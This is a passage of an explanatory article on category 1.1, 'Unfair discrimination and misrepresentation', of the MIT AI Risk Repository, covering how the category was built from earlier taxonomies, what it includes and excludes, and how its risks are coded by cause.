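# Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation in the MIT AI Risk Repository

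## What is category 1.1 of the MIT AI Risk Repository?

Category 1.1, "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", is a subdomain in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a free public database in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland collect risks of artificial intelligence that other authors have described. The researchers group these risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Category 1.1 is the first of three subdomains in Domain 1, "Discrimination and toxicity".

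Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, define the category as "unequal treatment of individuals or groups by AI". The treatment is often based on race, gender or another sensitive characteristic, and it leads to unfair outcomes for the groups and unfair representation of them. The definition has no closed list of characteristics, so age, disability or religion can also count. The treatment need not be intentional or illegal. The repository's website, *AI Risk Repository* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, has almost the same sentence but omits the second "unfair", which makes no practical difference.

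The other two subdomains of domain 1 are these:

- **1.2, Exposure to toxic content:** AI that puts harmful, abusive or inappropriate material in front of users, such as hate speech or encouragement to violence.
- **1.3, Unequal performance across groups:** AI that works less accurately or less effectively for some groups than for others.

Subdomain 1.3 sits close to 1.1, since a system that works badly for a group will often treat its members unfairly too.

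### Decisions and portrayals

The category's name combines two kinds of harm that fairness researchers usually treat separately. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity, as when a bank's scoring model, because of an applicant's ethnicity, denies a loan that the applicant would have repaid. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a social group in a demeaning, stereotyped or distorted way, or leaves the group out. An image model that draws doctors only as men causes representational harm to women, even though the picture itself doesn't deny any particular woman a job or a loan.

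The two terms come from a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford presented them to a much larger audience that December in a keynote at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). She complained that computer scientists had worked mostly on allocation, where the harm is immediate and easy to count, and had neglected representation, where it is slow, diffuse and hard to put into a formula.

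Slattery and colleagues use neither term when they describe 1.1, but their description covers both ideas. Their longer description, in a supplement, gives examples of bad decisions: wrongly rejected loan and mortgage applications, hiring that shuts out qualified candidates, and mistaken identifications that lead to unjust arrest. Its examples of bad portrayals are text and image outputs that reinforce stereotypes. Unjust arrest is an awkward example of allocation because it imposes a burden rather than withholding a good, though it fits if liberty counts as a good.

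The portrayals fit the short definition less easily than the decisions do. A picture of a male doctor does not obviously treat any individual in any way, so "unequal treatment" has to cover how a system depicts people as well as how it deals with them. The longer description confirms this broader meaning.

The supplement suggests that unfair discrimination and misrepresentation have a common cause. People hold overgeneralized beliefs about social groups, the same people design AI systems and supply the training data, and the models then learn the associations. A link between "doctor" and "man" can bias both a hiring tool and an image generator. This is a fair reason to list the two harms under one heading in a catalogue, but a weaker reason to group them when measuring harm, since comparing approval rates across groups may detect a biased lender but doesn't help with an image generator.

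### Who made the repository, and why

The 2026 paper has ten authors. Six of them, including Peter Slattery and Alexander Saeri, work at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing, and four of those are also at the University of Queensland. The others come from MIT's computer science laboratory, the Future of Life Institute, KU Leuven and Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative maintains the database.

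Slattery and colleagues started from the problem that the dozens of AI risk lists published by 2024 did not share a vocabulary. They compare this to what psychologists call jingle-jangle fallacies, in which people use one name for different things or different names for one thing. Their example is "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training set in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. Two organizations could both promise to address "privacy risk" and then do entirely different things.

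The other worry was that a company basing its safety plan on a single framework would miss whatever risks that framework left out. The frameworks in the review covered, on average, eight of the 24 subdomains in the finished taxonomy, with a range of one to 20. Earlier reviews of the field had mostly been narrative reviews, in which authors discuss the literature they happen to know. The few systematic reviews dealt only with generative AI or with artificial general intelligence. So the researchers searched the literature systematically, copied out every risk they found in the documents that qualified, and built a common classification from those risks.

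*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) first appeared as a preprint on 14 August 2024, with 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The repository added 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025), bringing the total to 74. The journal *Patterns* published the paper on 30 March 2026, with 1,725 risks from those 74 frameworks.

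The December 2025 update seems to be the latest version of the repository. It was still the newest one the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed in August 2026, and in June the Initiative gave the totals on the repository's page as more than 1,700 risks and 74 frameworks. Some pages still show older figures. In November 2026 the Initiative's *About Us* page had "more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks", roughly the totals in April 2025. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* counted 23 subdomains in September 2026. The one missing from that database's definitions is 7.6, on risks from several AI systems interacting. These differences don't affect 1.1, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in the same words as the paper.

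### The two taxonomies

The Domain Taxonomy, which includes 1.1, sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The authors adapted it from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. They placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%) in it and set the rest aside as too thinly described or not really risks. The domains overlap; AI-generated disinformation, for instance, fits under both misinformation and malicious actors. But the coders put each risk only in the most relevant subdomain. A passage mainly about surveillance that briefly mentions that it falls hardest on minorities would probably go under surveillance. The number of risks under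 1.1 is therefore likely to understate how often the literature brings up discrimination.

The Causal Taxonomy sorts the same risks by how they come about, using three variables. *Entity* records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk through a decision or action. *Intent* records whether the result is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Deployment here means use by end users and not only by developers. Each variable also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. Across the whole database, Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They classify 35% of risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it.

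The definition of 1.1 does not specify a cause, so discrimination can fall almost anywhere in the Causal Taxonomy. It is intentional if a developer programs a system to be biased, and unintentional if the system becomes biased because its training data were incomplete. In the unintentional case, the entity depends on the author's wording. It is human if the author writes that engineers chose poor data, and AI if the author describes the same failure as a model making biased decisions. The coders followed the author's wording and tried not to guess what lay behind it, so the split between humans and AI partly reflects how people write about bias.

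### Risk entries and incidents

Each row in the repository is a risk entry. It describes a possible harm that somebody has warned about and gives the source document's title and authors, supporting quotations, page numbers and the codes from both taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues define AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" in connection with developing or deploying AI, a definition borrowed from the Society for Risk Analysis. They did not record how likely or severe each risk is. A large number of entries under 1.1 would therefore show that people who write AI frameworks worry a great deal about discrimination, but not how often AI systems discriminate.

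An incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. For example, a framework's sentence "hiring algorithms may disadvantage women" can become a risk entry, while a news report that a particular company's hiring tool marked down women's applications in a particular year describes an incident. In its guidance, the MIT AI Risk Initiative tells AI assistants that answer questions about its data to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks.

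Some of the frameworks in the repository are based on incidents that have already happened, not on predictions. The nine added in December 2025 include a taxonomy of generative-AI failures by Li and colleagues, drawn from 499 publicly reported incidents, and another by Stanley and Lettie, drawn from 135 incidents with chatbots. The database lists their categories as risk entries like any others. An entry may therefore be based on real cases, but it describes a type of harm rather than a particular case.

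The cases themselves are in the AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Members of the public and experts submit reports, editors review them, and each incident gets a number and links to the reports about it. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.

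The AI Incident Tracker, which Simon Mylius developed and leads at MIT FutureTech, links these incidents to category 1.1. It uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and label each incident with the repository's two taxonomies, among other scales. By November 2026, it had classified 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page. The tracker applies 1.1 to incidents, although Slattery and colleagues originally built their categories to sort warnings in documents.

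## How was the category put together from earlier taxonomies?

Slattery and colleagues collected other people's lists of AI risks rather than starting from a theory of discrimination. They used one of those lists as a first draft and changed it wherever the collected risks did not fit. Category 1.1 seems to come from two headings in that draft, one on stereotypes and unfair discrimination and one on social norms that exclude people.

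### Finding the documents

The team registered its protocol in April 2024 and on 4 April searched the academic index Scopus and seven preprint archives. A record's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for artificial intelligence, one of "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search retrieved 17,288 records. It did not use the terms "bias", "fairness" or "discrimination", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract covered only biased algorithms.

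Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves promising records to the front of the queue. To check the screening, they had chosen four key papers that it should find. One of the four was still several thousand records down the queue when they were otherwise ready to stop, so they switched to a different model, which found it almost at once. The four included the 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, so the team already considered it a central paper before choosing it as the draft.

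The first round ended with 43 documents. The database search supplied 21 of them, and the team found the other 22 by following citations and asking authors and other experts what was missing. The team later added 31 documents from recommendations. It accepted 22 of the 44 recommended up to March 2025, but only nine of 78 between then and December 2025.

Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded any document about a single kind of risk. Their own example is content "solely focused on different types of unfair decision-making". They added this rule after registering the protocol, to keep only the most relevant documents. The rule is sensible for a catalogue of all AI risks, which specialist taxonomies could have dominated. But it means that 1.1 rests on what generalists wrote about discrimination, often in a paragraph or two among a dozen other risks, and not on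 the work of people who specialize in classifying unfairness. The team also excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector, place or tool. A taxonomy of bias in lending would have been excluded both for covering a single kind of risk and for covering a single sector.

The team doesn't seem to have applied the single-risk rule very strictly. It included a paper by Coghlan and Parker on harm to animals and a report by Hammond and colleagues on interactions between AI systems, although the risks in each fell under only one subdomain. The original taxonomy had no subdomain for the subject of the Hammond report, but the current version has one, 7.6. A specialist taxonomy of discrimination might have changed subdomain 1.1 in a similar way, perhaps by splitting it, but the 74 documents don't include one.

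### Best-fit framework synthesis

The method for turning these documents into one taxonomy comes from health research. Carroll, Booth and Cooper published a worked example in 2011, a review of people's views on taking drugs that might prevent disease. It goes like this:

1. The reviewers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose.
2. They sort the collected material into its categories.
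3. They set aside whatever doesn't fit and look for themes in it.
4. They change the framework to make room for those themes, by widening a category, adding one or rearranging the whole.
5. They sort more material into the new version, and repeat until all the relevant material has a place.

This method saves time because it gives a team a structure from the start, whereas a team with no framework has to compare hundreds of risks with one another before any structure appears. Slattery and colleagues used it twice, once for each of their taxonomies.

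The repository's creators based the Domain Taxonomy on Weidinger's paper because it and related papers were among the most cited in the review, its categories were among the most comprehensive, and Weidinger's team had revised them over several publications. In November 2025 Google Scholar listed 668 citations for the paper and 1,106 for *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an earlier preprint by much the same team. The categories also resembled those in many other lists, which is useful for a common vocabulary. A clear drawback was that the paper covered only language models.

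### What the starting taxonomy says about discrimination

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind identified 21 risks through workshops there and a literature review. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (2022) groups these risks into six areas. The first, "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion", has four entries.

"Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination" is about models that learn demeaning associations from books and web pages. The paper cites a test in which the language model GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases when completing analogies, and a finding that DeepMind's own model Gopher associated occupations with gender. The authors warn that some prejudices follow local hierarchies, such as caste, which makes them hard for people elsewhere to anticipate. They also name allocative and representational harm as possible results of using a biased model,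 so one heading already covered both in 2022.

A model can express "exclusionary norms" without expressing any hostile or false belief about the people it excludes. The paper's example is a model that defines a family as a married heterosexual couple with a child related to them by blood, which leaves out every other kind of family. Weidinger and colleagues also worry that a model trained on the language of one period may preserve that period's norms after society has moved on. Their evidence here is weaker. They cite a finding that GPT-3 often answers with a common name such as "America" when the right answer is a rarer one, such as a town in Namibia. That shows a bias toward frequent words, but it doesn't by itself show that the model excludes social groups.

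One of the other two entries covers hate speech and offensive language, and the other covers lower performance for some languages and social groups. The example for the second is Javanese, which more than 80 million people speak, but nobody has made a systematic effort to build labelled training data for it.

Weidinger and colleagues considered only "raw" language models and, apart from conversational agents, set aside risks that depend on a particular application, such as lending, hiring or policing. The draft therefore had a good deal on how models portray people and very little on how institutions use models to make decisions about them.

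### Four headings become three

The supplement to Slattery and colleagues' paper includes a log of changes to the draft taxonomy. Alexander Saeri, one of the lead authors, coded 100 risks against Weidinger's categories and discussed the results with Peter Slattery, and the team then wrote version 2. Saeri coded another 100 risks and discussed them with a larger group, which led to version 3. The log prints each version in full but doesn't trace every heading to its successor, so the table matches headings by name and position.

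| Weidinger and colleagues | Version 2, after 100 risks | Version 3, after 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | 1.1 Social stereotypes, unfair discrimination | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| 1.3 Exclusionary norms | 1.3 Misrepresentation and exclusion | No separate category |
| 1.2 Hate speech and offensive language | 1.2 Offensive content | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content |
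| 1.4 Lower performance for some languages and social groups | 1.4 Unchanged | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups |
| 5.1 Promoting harmful stereotypes by implying gender or ethnic identity | No separate category | No separate category |

The name of 1.1 appears to combine parts of two version 2 headings. "Unfair discrimination" comes from the old 1.1 and "misrepresentation" from the old 1.3, while the new name omits "stereotypes" and "exclusion".

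The log contains no explanation for merging the two categories. It does contain a general reason for changing labels at this stage, which is that the taxonomy had to work for more than language models. Some of the source documents discussed other kinds of AI, so the team rewrote several labels and criteria to cover decisions and actions as well as generated text. That could explain why "social stereotypes" left the title, since the phrase doesn't suit a category that includes a credit-scoring system, but it doesn't explain the merger. The log also contains no explanation for why lethal autonomous weapons had a category in version 2 and none in version 3. The team recorded additions and a later split more carefully than mergers.

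The following explanation is inference. One likely reason is that there were too few cases to justify two categories. About 6% of risks in the finished database fall under 1.1, and at that rate the first 200 would have included only about a dozen. Another likely reason is that coders had to put each risk in a single category, and many source documents mention biased decisions and stereotyped portrayals together. With two categories, coders would have had to choose one even when the source did not distinguish between them.

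The merger also lost some detail. The long description of 1.1 uses the word "exclude" only for what happens to people when others act on stereotypes about them. It omits norms that leave people out without any stereotype, and norms that a model preserves after they have changed. The definition of "family" could still count as unfair representation, but a reader who had only the repository's text might not think of it.

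Weidinger's category 5.1 disappeared earlier, between the draft and version 2. It concerns the identity that a conversational system seems to have. An assistant with a woman's name and voice, for instance, can suggest that assisting is women's work. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study of five commercial voice assistants in South Korea, all of which had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. Slattery and colleagues do not say where this risk went. It fits most naturally in 1.1, because Weidinger's paper calls the harm representational. But a coder could also have put it in the new taxonomy's 5.1, on overreliance, which covers people who treat AI systems as human.

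Saeri then coded the remaining 577 risks, which brought the total to 777. The team wrote the short definition of each subdomain after this first round of coding. The coding rules in that round therefore relied on descriptions from Weidinger's papers, and the definition of 1.1 summarized the risks already placed in the category. Documents added later were coded with the definition already in place. The last big change, splitting dangerous capabilities from misaligned goals, did not change Domain 1.

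### What other documents added

Jess Graham, another of the authors, wrote the long description of 1.1 from the coded risks, and all the authors reviewed it. It doesn't cite any of Weidinger's three papers. The draft supplied much of the heading, but the text underneath relies on five other documents:

- **Wirtz and colleagues (2022)**, on the governance of AI, for the point that people program the systems, supply the data and decide how to process it.
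- **Wirtz and colleagues (2020)**, on AI in public administration, for wrongly rejected loans and for discriminatory hiring.
- **Shelby and colleagues (2023)**, a taxonomy of the harms of algorithmic systems, for the same two examples and for the only direct quotation, about portraying groups "as lower status and less deserving of respect".
- **Kumar and Singh (2023)**, on ethical issues in AI development, for hiring and for mistaken identification by the police.
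- **Paes and colleagues (2023)**, on the social impacts of AI, for mistaken identification again.

These documents added the decisions that Weidinger's paper had mostly left out. Shelby's taxonomy covers both unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, and it probably did the most to unify the description.

### The most widely mentioned risk

Risks under 1.1 appear in 63% of the documents, more than for any other subdomain. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm come next at 60%. Slattery and colleagues left out two of the 74 documents because they contained no risk that fit the taxonomy, so 63% is about 45 of 72 documents.

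Yet 1.1 accounts for only 6% of the risks, while toxic content accounts for 8% despite appearing in just 33% of the documents. The 6% is around 100 entries, or a little over two for each document that mentions discrimination, compared with more than five for each document that mentions toxic content. A category's share of risks depends heavily on how finely authors divide the subject. An author who lists hate speech, violence and pornography separately produces three entries, while one who writes a single paragraph on "bias and discrimination" produces one.

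Both figures are unchanged from when the repository held 65 documents. Five of the nine documents added in December 2025 mention discrimination, close enough to the earlier proportion that the rounded share stayed at 63%.

Like the number of entries, the 63% reflects what authors worry about, not how often or how badly AI systems discriminate. It measures even that worry only roughly, because a document counts once whether it has a chapter on discrimination or a sentence. The documents are also not independent. Three come from Weidinger's team and two from Wirtz's, and 20 of the 74 used a narrative review or survey of existing literature, the most common method. Authors who read the same earlier lists will tend to repeat the same headings.

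### One coder and a borrowed lens

A single reviewer coded each risk and consulted colleagues where that seemed useful. Saeri assigned the domain codes for the first 777 risks. For risks added later, coders referred unclear cases to the core research team, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). Consulting others only on difficult cases misses those where the coder is confident but someone else would have disagreed.

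The team took more care over selecting documents than over coding the risks in them. Before screening, two reviewers judged the same 23 records and agreed on 21. They later both checked a tenth of the full texts and agreed on all of them. Slattery and colleagues report no agreement figure for the coding, and they acknowledge that having two people extract and code each risk would have reduced the chance of bias or error.

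The AI Risk Repository acknowledges a second weakness of its method. The starting framework acts as a "lens" on the source documents, so the finished categories may not match how the documents' writers thought about their subject. The paper responds that the coders kept to each source's own wording.

Following a source's wording guards against misreading it, but the coder still has to choose among categories that someone else drew up. The method also prompts changes mainly when a risk fits no existing category, so a risk that fits one badly can stay there unnoticed. Most of the risks that did not fit Weidinger's draft were about AI safety, security and governance, and the team added most of the new categories in those areas. The draft already covered discrimination, so the team renamed categories in that part and made one merger but did not redesign it. If the team had started from Shelby's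 taxonomy, which treats representational and allocative harms as separate classes, 1.1 might well have been two categories.

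## What falls inside the category, and what falls outside?

Most of the definition of 1.1 is easy to apply, but it is unclear whether "unequal treatment" includes a rule that is the same for everyone but hurts one group more. It is also unclear whether a case has to involve both "unfair outcomes and unfair representation", as the "and" suggests.

### Equal rules with unequal effects

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or age. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others, without adequate justification.

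The Future of Privacy Forum's chart *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025) has an example of each. A hiring tool that rejects applicants by birth year treats them differently because of their age. A tool that filters applicants by how close they live to work applies the same rule to everyone but can exclude people of color. According to the chart, the birth-year tool is illegal and the distance filter is typically legal but unfair, though the line between the two depends on the jurisdiction.

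The repository uses the category to cover more than disparate treatment, although "unequal treatment" sounds like only that when read literally. In their long description of 1.1, Slattery and colleagues write that erroneous associations can "systematically disadvantage certain groups", and they don't require that the system look at anyone's group. The broader use also appears in a 1.1 record on PromptRiskDB, a separate website that republishes the repository's records, about AI judgements with "an unjust impact on specific populations". Another 1.1 record there, from a UK government document, warns that deleting race and gender from the training data has generally not cured bias, because a model can infer both from names and locations.

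The narrow reading would also leave out much of what worries people about AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* explains that systems can pick up discrimination from their training data and from design and deployment choices, even if no designer is prejudiced. The Biden White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* asked developers to guard against proxies for demographic features and to keep testing for disparities after release.

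A disparity must also be unfair to fall inside the category, and formal tests of fairness can disagree. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) mentions two such tests, demographic parity and equalized odds. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants from one group would repay a loan, and 60 of every 100 from another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those applicants. It satisfies equalized odds, which requires equal error rates in both groups, because it makes no errors. But it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Slattery and colleagues don't choose between such tests, so whether the gap counts as a 1.1 risk depends largely on whether the source document presents it as unfair.

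### Outcomes, representation or both

A case belongs in the category if it involves either an unfair decision about people or an unfair portrayal of them. The long description gives examples of each in separate sentences, and requiring both would exclude most of those examples. The category therefore covers a lender that unfairly rejects an application without portraying the applicant, as well as a chatbot that repeats a stereotype when it isn't making a decision about anyone.

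The word "misrepresentation" in the title causes a different problem because it suggests that the portrayal must be false, which Engelmann and Susser argue is the wrong test. They cite Safiya Noble's work on commercial image search, where "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results were more or less accurate but still reinforced an unequal ranking of the sexes. Engelmann and Susser would call this misrecognition, a portrayal that lowers a group's standing and makes it harder for members to take part in society as equals.

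Accurate but harmful search results would probably fall under 1.1 by the short definition, which requires a representation to be unfair but not necessarily false. The long description is less helpful, because it starts from "inaccurate and overgeneralized beliefs" about groups. Flattering stereotypes are hard to classify for a similar reason. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) counts them as stereotyping and gives the "model minority" myth as an example. That myth is an overgeneralized belief, but it doesn't present anyone as "lower status", the kind of portrayal Slattery and colleagues describe.

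Corvi and colleagues also distinguish a portrayal from the harm it may cause. They draw on the philosophy of language, which separates what a speaker does in saying something from what happens as a result. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and the arrival of the salt is its effect. In their account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are things a system does, and the harm is their effect of cementing an unjust social hierarchy. They criticize the literature for using "harm" for both, and the repository's 2024 preprint is one of their examples.

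The complaint fits 1.1 fairly well. "Unequal treatment" and "unfair representation" are both things a system does, while "unfair outcomes" are effects. The definition nevertheless lists unfair representation as a result. In practice, a demeaning output can count without evidence that it injured anyone. Corvi and colleagues reach much the same position with a different argument. They hold that an output entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system generates it, which is a strong claim because it applies even to outputs nobody reads.

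### Shelby's five classes of harm

The repository's long description relies heavily on *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) and cites its 2023 conference version. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms into five classes. Slattery and colleagues report which subdomains Shelby's risks were assigned to, but not which risk was assigned to which subdomain, so the table matches risks to subdomains by their definitions.

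| Class in Shelby and colleagues | What it includes | Closest subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural | 1.1 |
| Allocative | Lost opportunities and economic loss | Mostly 1.1 |
| Quality-of-service | Alienation, extra effort and lost benefits when a system works worse for a group | 1.3 |
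| Interpersonal | Loss of control, violence and harassment, damage to health, privacy violations | 2.1 (privacy), 4.3 (fraud and manipulation), 5.2 (loss of autonomy) |
| Societal | Damage to information, culture, politics, the economy and the environment | 3.1 (false information), 4.1 (disinformation and surveillance), 6.1 (concentration of power), 6.6 (environment) |

Quality-of-service harms match 1.3 very closely. Shelby and colleagues divide these harms into alienation, increased labor, and loss of service or benefit, and the definition of 1.3 mentions "reduced benefits, increased effort, and alienation of users". One of their examples is speech recognition with a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

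Allocative harms fit 1.1 less well. Shelby and colleagues illustrate economic loss with language models that undercut artists by capitalizing on their ideas, which does not involve unequal treatment of a social group. This example would fit 6.3, on the devaluation of human effort, but Slattery and colleagues list nothing from Shelby there.

Other researchers group these harms differently. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), work on generative AI often separates allocative harm from representational harm, which includes stereotyping, denigration and poor quality of service. The codebook in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) puts stereotyping, toxic content and worse performance for some groups under one heading, while the repository would put them in three subdomains.

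### One category or two?

Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation can be grouped together because biased associations contribute to both. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes how skewed training data can lead a model to encode assumptions about who is creditworthy, employable or deserving of services. It cites a finding that language models used in hiring can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalized dialects.

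*Position is Power* (2025) has more direct evidence. It compared models given demographic information in the user's message with models given it in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. With the information in the system prompt, the models described demographic groups more negatively and also allocated resources among them differently. If portrayals and decisions had a common source, one change in the setup would affect both, as it did here, though this doesn't prove that the negative descriptions caused the decisions.

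The first argument for two categories is that the harms have different victims. A biased loan refusal harms an identifiable person, the applicant, while a demeaning portrayal affects a whole group, including people who have never used the system. Engelmann and Susser rely here on the political theorist Nancy Fraser, who treats the distribution of resources and the recognition of equal status as separate dimensions of justice. Fraser's example is a Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop. He has plenty of money but lacks equal status, so more money would not solve the problem.

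The evidence differs too. An auditor can compare approval rates, whereas Engelmann and Susser consider questions of representation "intrinsically qualitative". Some researchers do count portrayals, though, for instance by checking how often image search describes women as "beautiful" and men as "leaders". Decisions are also hard to audit. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier audits of language models reached contradictory results, sometimes for the same model, with several finding a bias in favor of women and ethnic minorities. The results seem to depend a good deal on whether the auditor asks the model to rate one candidate or compare several.

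Perhaps the best reason to split the category is that discrimination and misrepresentation call for different remedies. A lender can change its approval rule and compensate the people it rejected. The usual remedy for a harmful portrayal is to make the model more accurate, but greater accuracy would not have fixed Noble's search results. It is also unclear who should decide what an accurate portrayal of a group would be, since its members may disagree.

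A shared origin in training data is a weak reason for combining discrimination and misrepresentation, because Slattery and colleagues also trace toxic content and unequal performance to training data, yet give each its own subdomain. The Domain Taxonomy is also supposed to sort risks by hazard or harm, while a separate taxonomy covers causes. A better, practical reason for the joint category is that many source documents don't separate the two harms. For example, one framework in the repository has the heading "Discrimination and Stereotype Reproduction", according to a record on PromptRiskDB.

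### One label for each risk

A case can fit the definition of subdomain 1.1 and still be filed elsewhere, because the coders file each risk only under the most relevant subdomain. Unlike the Causal Taxonomy, the Domain Taxonomy has no "other" option for mixed cases, and it has no stated order of priority for ties. Overlap is common. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they reviewed.

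**A biased loan refusal** clearly falls under 1.1, since the long description mentions it. But if a bank's model predicts repayment less accurately for immigrants because few of them appear in its data, an author might describe the problem as unequal accuracy, and then 1.3 would fit better.

**A face-recognition error that leads to a wrongful arrest** could fall under 1.1 or 1.3. Slattery and colleagues include misidentification and unjust arrest in their description of 1.1. This is a little surprising, because face recognition is usually criticised for making more mistakes for some groups, and 1.3 covers accuracy that depends on group membership. Shelby and colleagues list wrongful arrest among political and civic harms. The case seems to fit 1.1 when the description centres on the injustice to the person arrested, and 1.3 when it centres on the error rates. If nothing suggests that the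 person's group played a part, neither fits well, and the case looks more like 7.3, which covers systems that fail to perform reliably.

A slur from a chatbot demeans a group, so it meets the definition of subdomain 1.1. But it probably belongs in 1.2, because "hate speech" is the first example in that definition. Subdomain 1.2 is about the user who has to read the content, whereas 1.1 is about the group the content portrays.

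A politely worded stereotype is harder to classify. Corvi and colleagues illustrate stereotyping with the claim that gay men are not very masculine, which contains no slur. They took it from ToxiGen, a dataset for training software to detect implicit toxicity, so the same sentence can illustrate either stereotyping or toxicity. The better label seems to be 1.1, because the objection is to what the sentence implies about gay men, not to offensive language. The repository supports this choice, since Shelby's paper has a whole subtype on demeaning social groups and Slattery and colleagues filed nothing from it under 1.2.

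Attempts to prevent toxic content can cause discrimination. Shelby and colleagues cite studies in which toxicity classifiers were more likely to flag text that merely mentioned disability or LGBTQ identities. A platform that removes such posts to shield its users from toxic content would silence the people it meant to protect, which would be a 1.1 risk.

**A false criminal accusation against a named person.** If a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for a local politician, most people would say that it misrepresented the politician. The repository classifies this as 3.1, "False or misleading information", because the falsehood isn't connected to a social group. The fit is imperfect, since the definition of 3.1 mainly covers people who believe false information and barely covers the person it defames. If the accusations followed a pattern tied to a social group, the label would change to 1.1.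 An example that belongs in 1.1 is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding, cited by Shelby and colleagues, that searches for Black-identifying first names produced a higher percentage of ads with the word "arrest" than searches for white-identifying names.

**Deliberately using software to screen out older job applicants** also falls under 1.1. The words "by AI" don't exclude cases where a person makes the decision and the software only carries it out, because the repository counts bias that someone programs in on purpose as an intentional risk. An age filter doesn't fit Domain 4, on malicious actors, whose subdomains deal with disinformation, weapons, fraud and similar misuse. The employer's intent belongs in the Causal Taxonomy, where the case would count as human and intentional.

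### Whom the authors blame

Very few entries under 1.1 look like the employer's age filter. The table compares the causes of 1.1 risks with the causes of all risks in the repository.

| | 1.1 | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity:** AI | 71% | 42% |
| Human | 13% | 38% |
| Other | 16% | 20% |
| **Intent:** Unintentional | 78% | 35% |
| Intentional | 2% | 35% |
| Other | 20% | 30% |
| **Timing:** After deployment | 61% | 62% |
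| Before deployment | 16% | 13% |
| Other | 23% | 25% |

In 64% of the entries in subdomain 1.1, an AI system causes the risk unintentionally. Humans cause it unintentionally in 8% and intentionally in 2%, or about two entries. These frameworks evidently treat AI discrimination as something that AI systems cause by accident.

Because the coders followed each source's wording, these figures show how the sources present the risk, not what causes discrimination. For example, the record on "unjust impact" describes how AI systems inherit biases from historical data and emphasizes that developers need to build fairer systems. The coders still coded the entity as AI, presumably because AI is the subject of the sentences that describe the harm.

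In the long description of 1.1, however, Slattery and colleagues write that human beliefs and behavior shape "every part of the design, development, and deployment of AI". If so, nearly every entry in the category has a human cause somewhere. They acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that assigning each risk to either a human or an AI source is a simplification, because many risks come from the interaction of the two.

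The simplification matters if someone acts on the numbers. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI systems through technical standards. For 1.1, following that suggestion would put most of the effort into technical standards and very little into training the people who choose the data, even though Slattery and colleagues attribute the bias to people in their description of 1.1.

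## How does the AI Incident Tracker apply the category to real events?

A language model assigns each incident in the AI Incident Tracker to one subdomain, and people have checked only a small sample of these assignments. An incident appears under subdomain 1.1 only if somebody reported it and the model gave it that label.

### From news reports to labels

Simon Mylius built the tool as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and by April 2025 he had run it on the whole AI Incident Database (AIID). His main reason, given in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), is that the number of incidents could grow faster than people can read about them. A program can also apply a new taxonomy to old incidents.

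The 2025 version worked like this:

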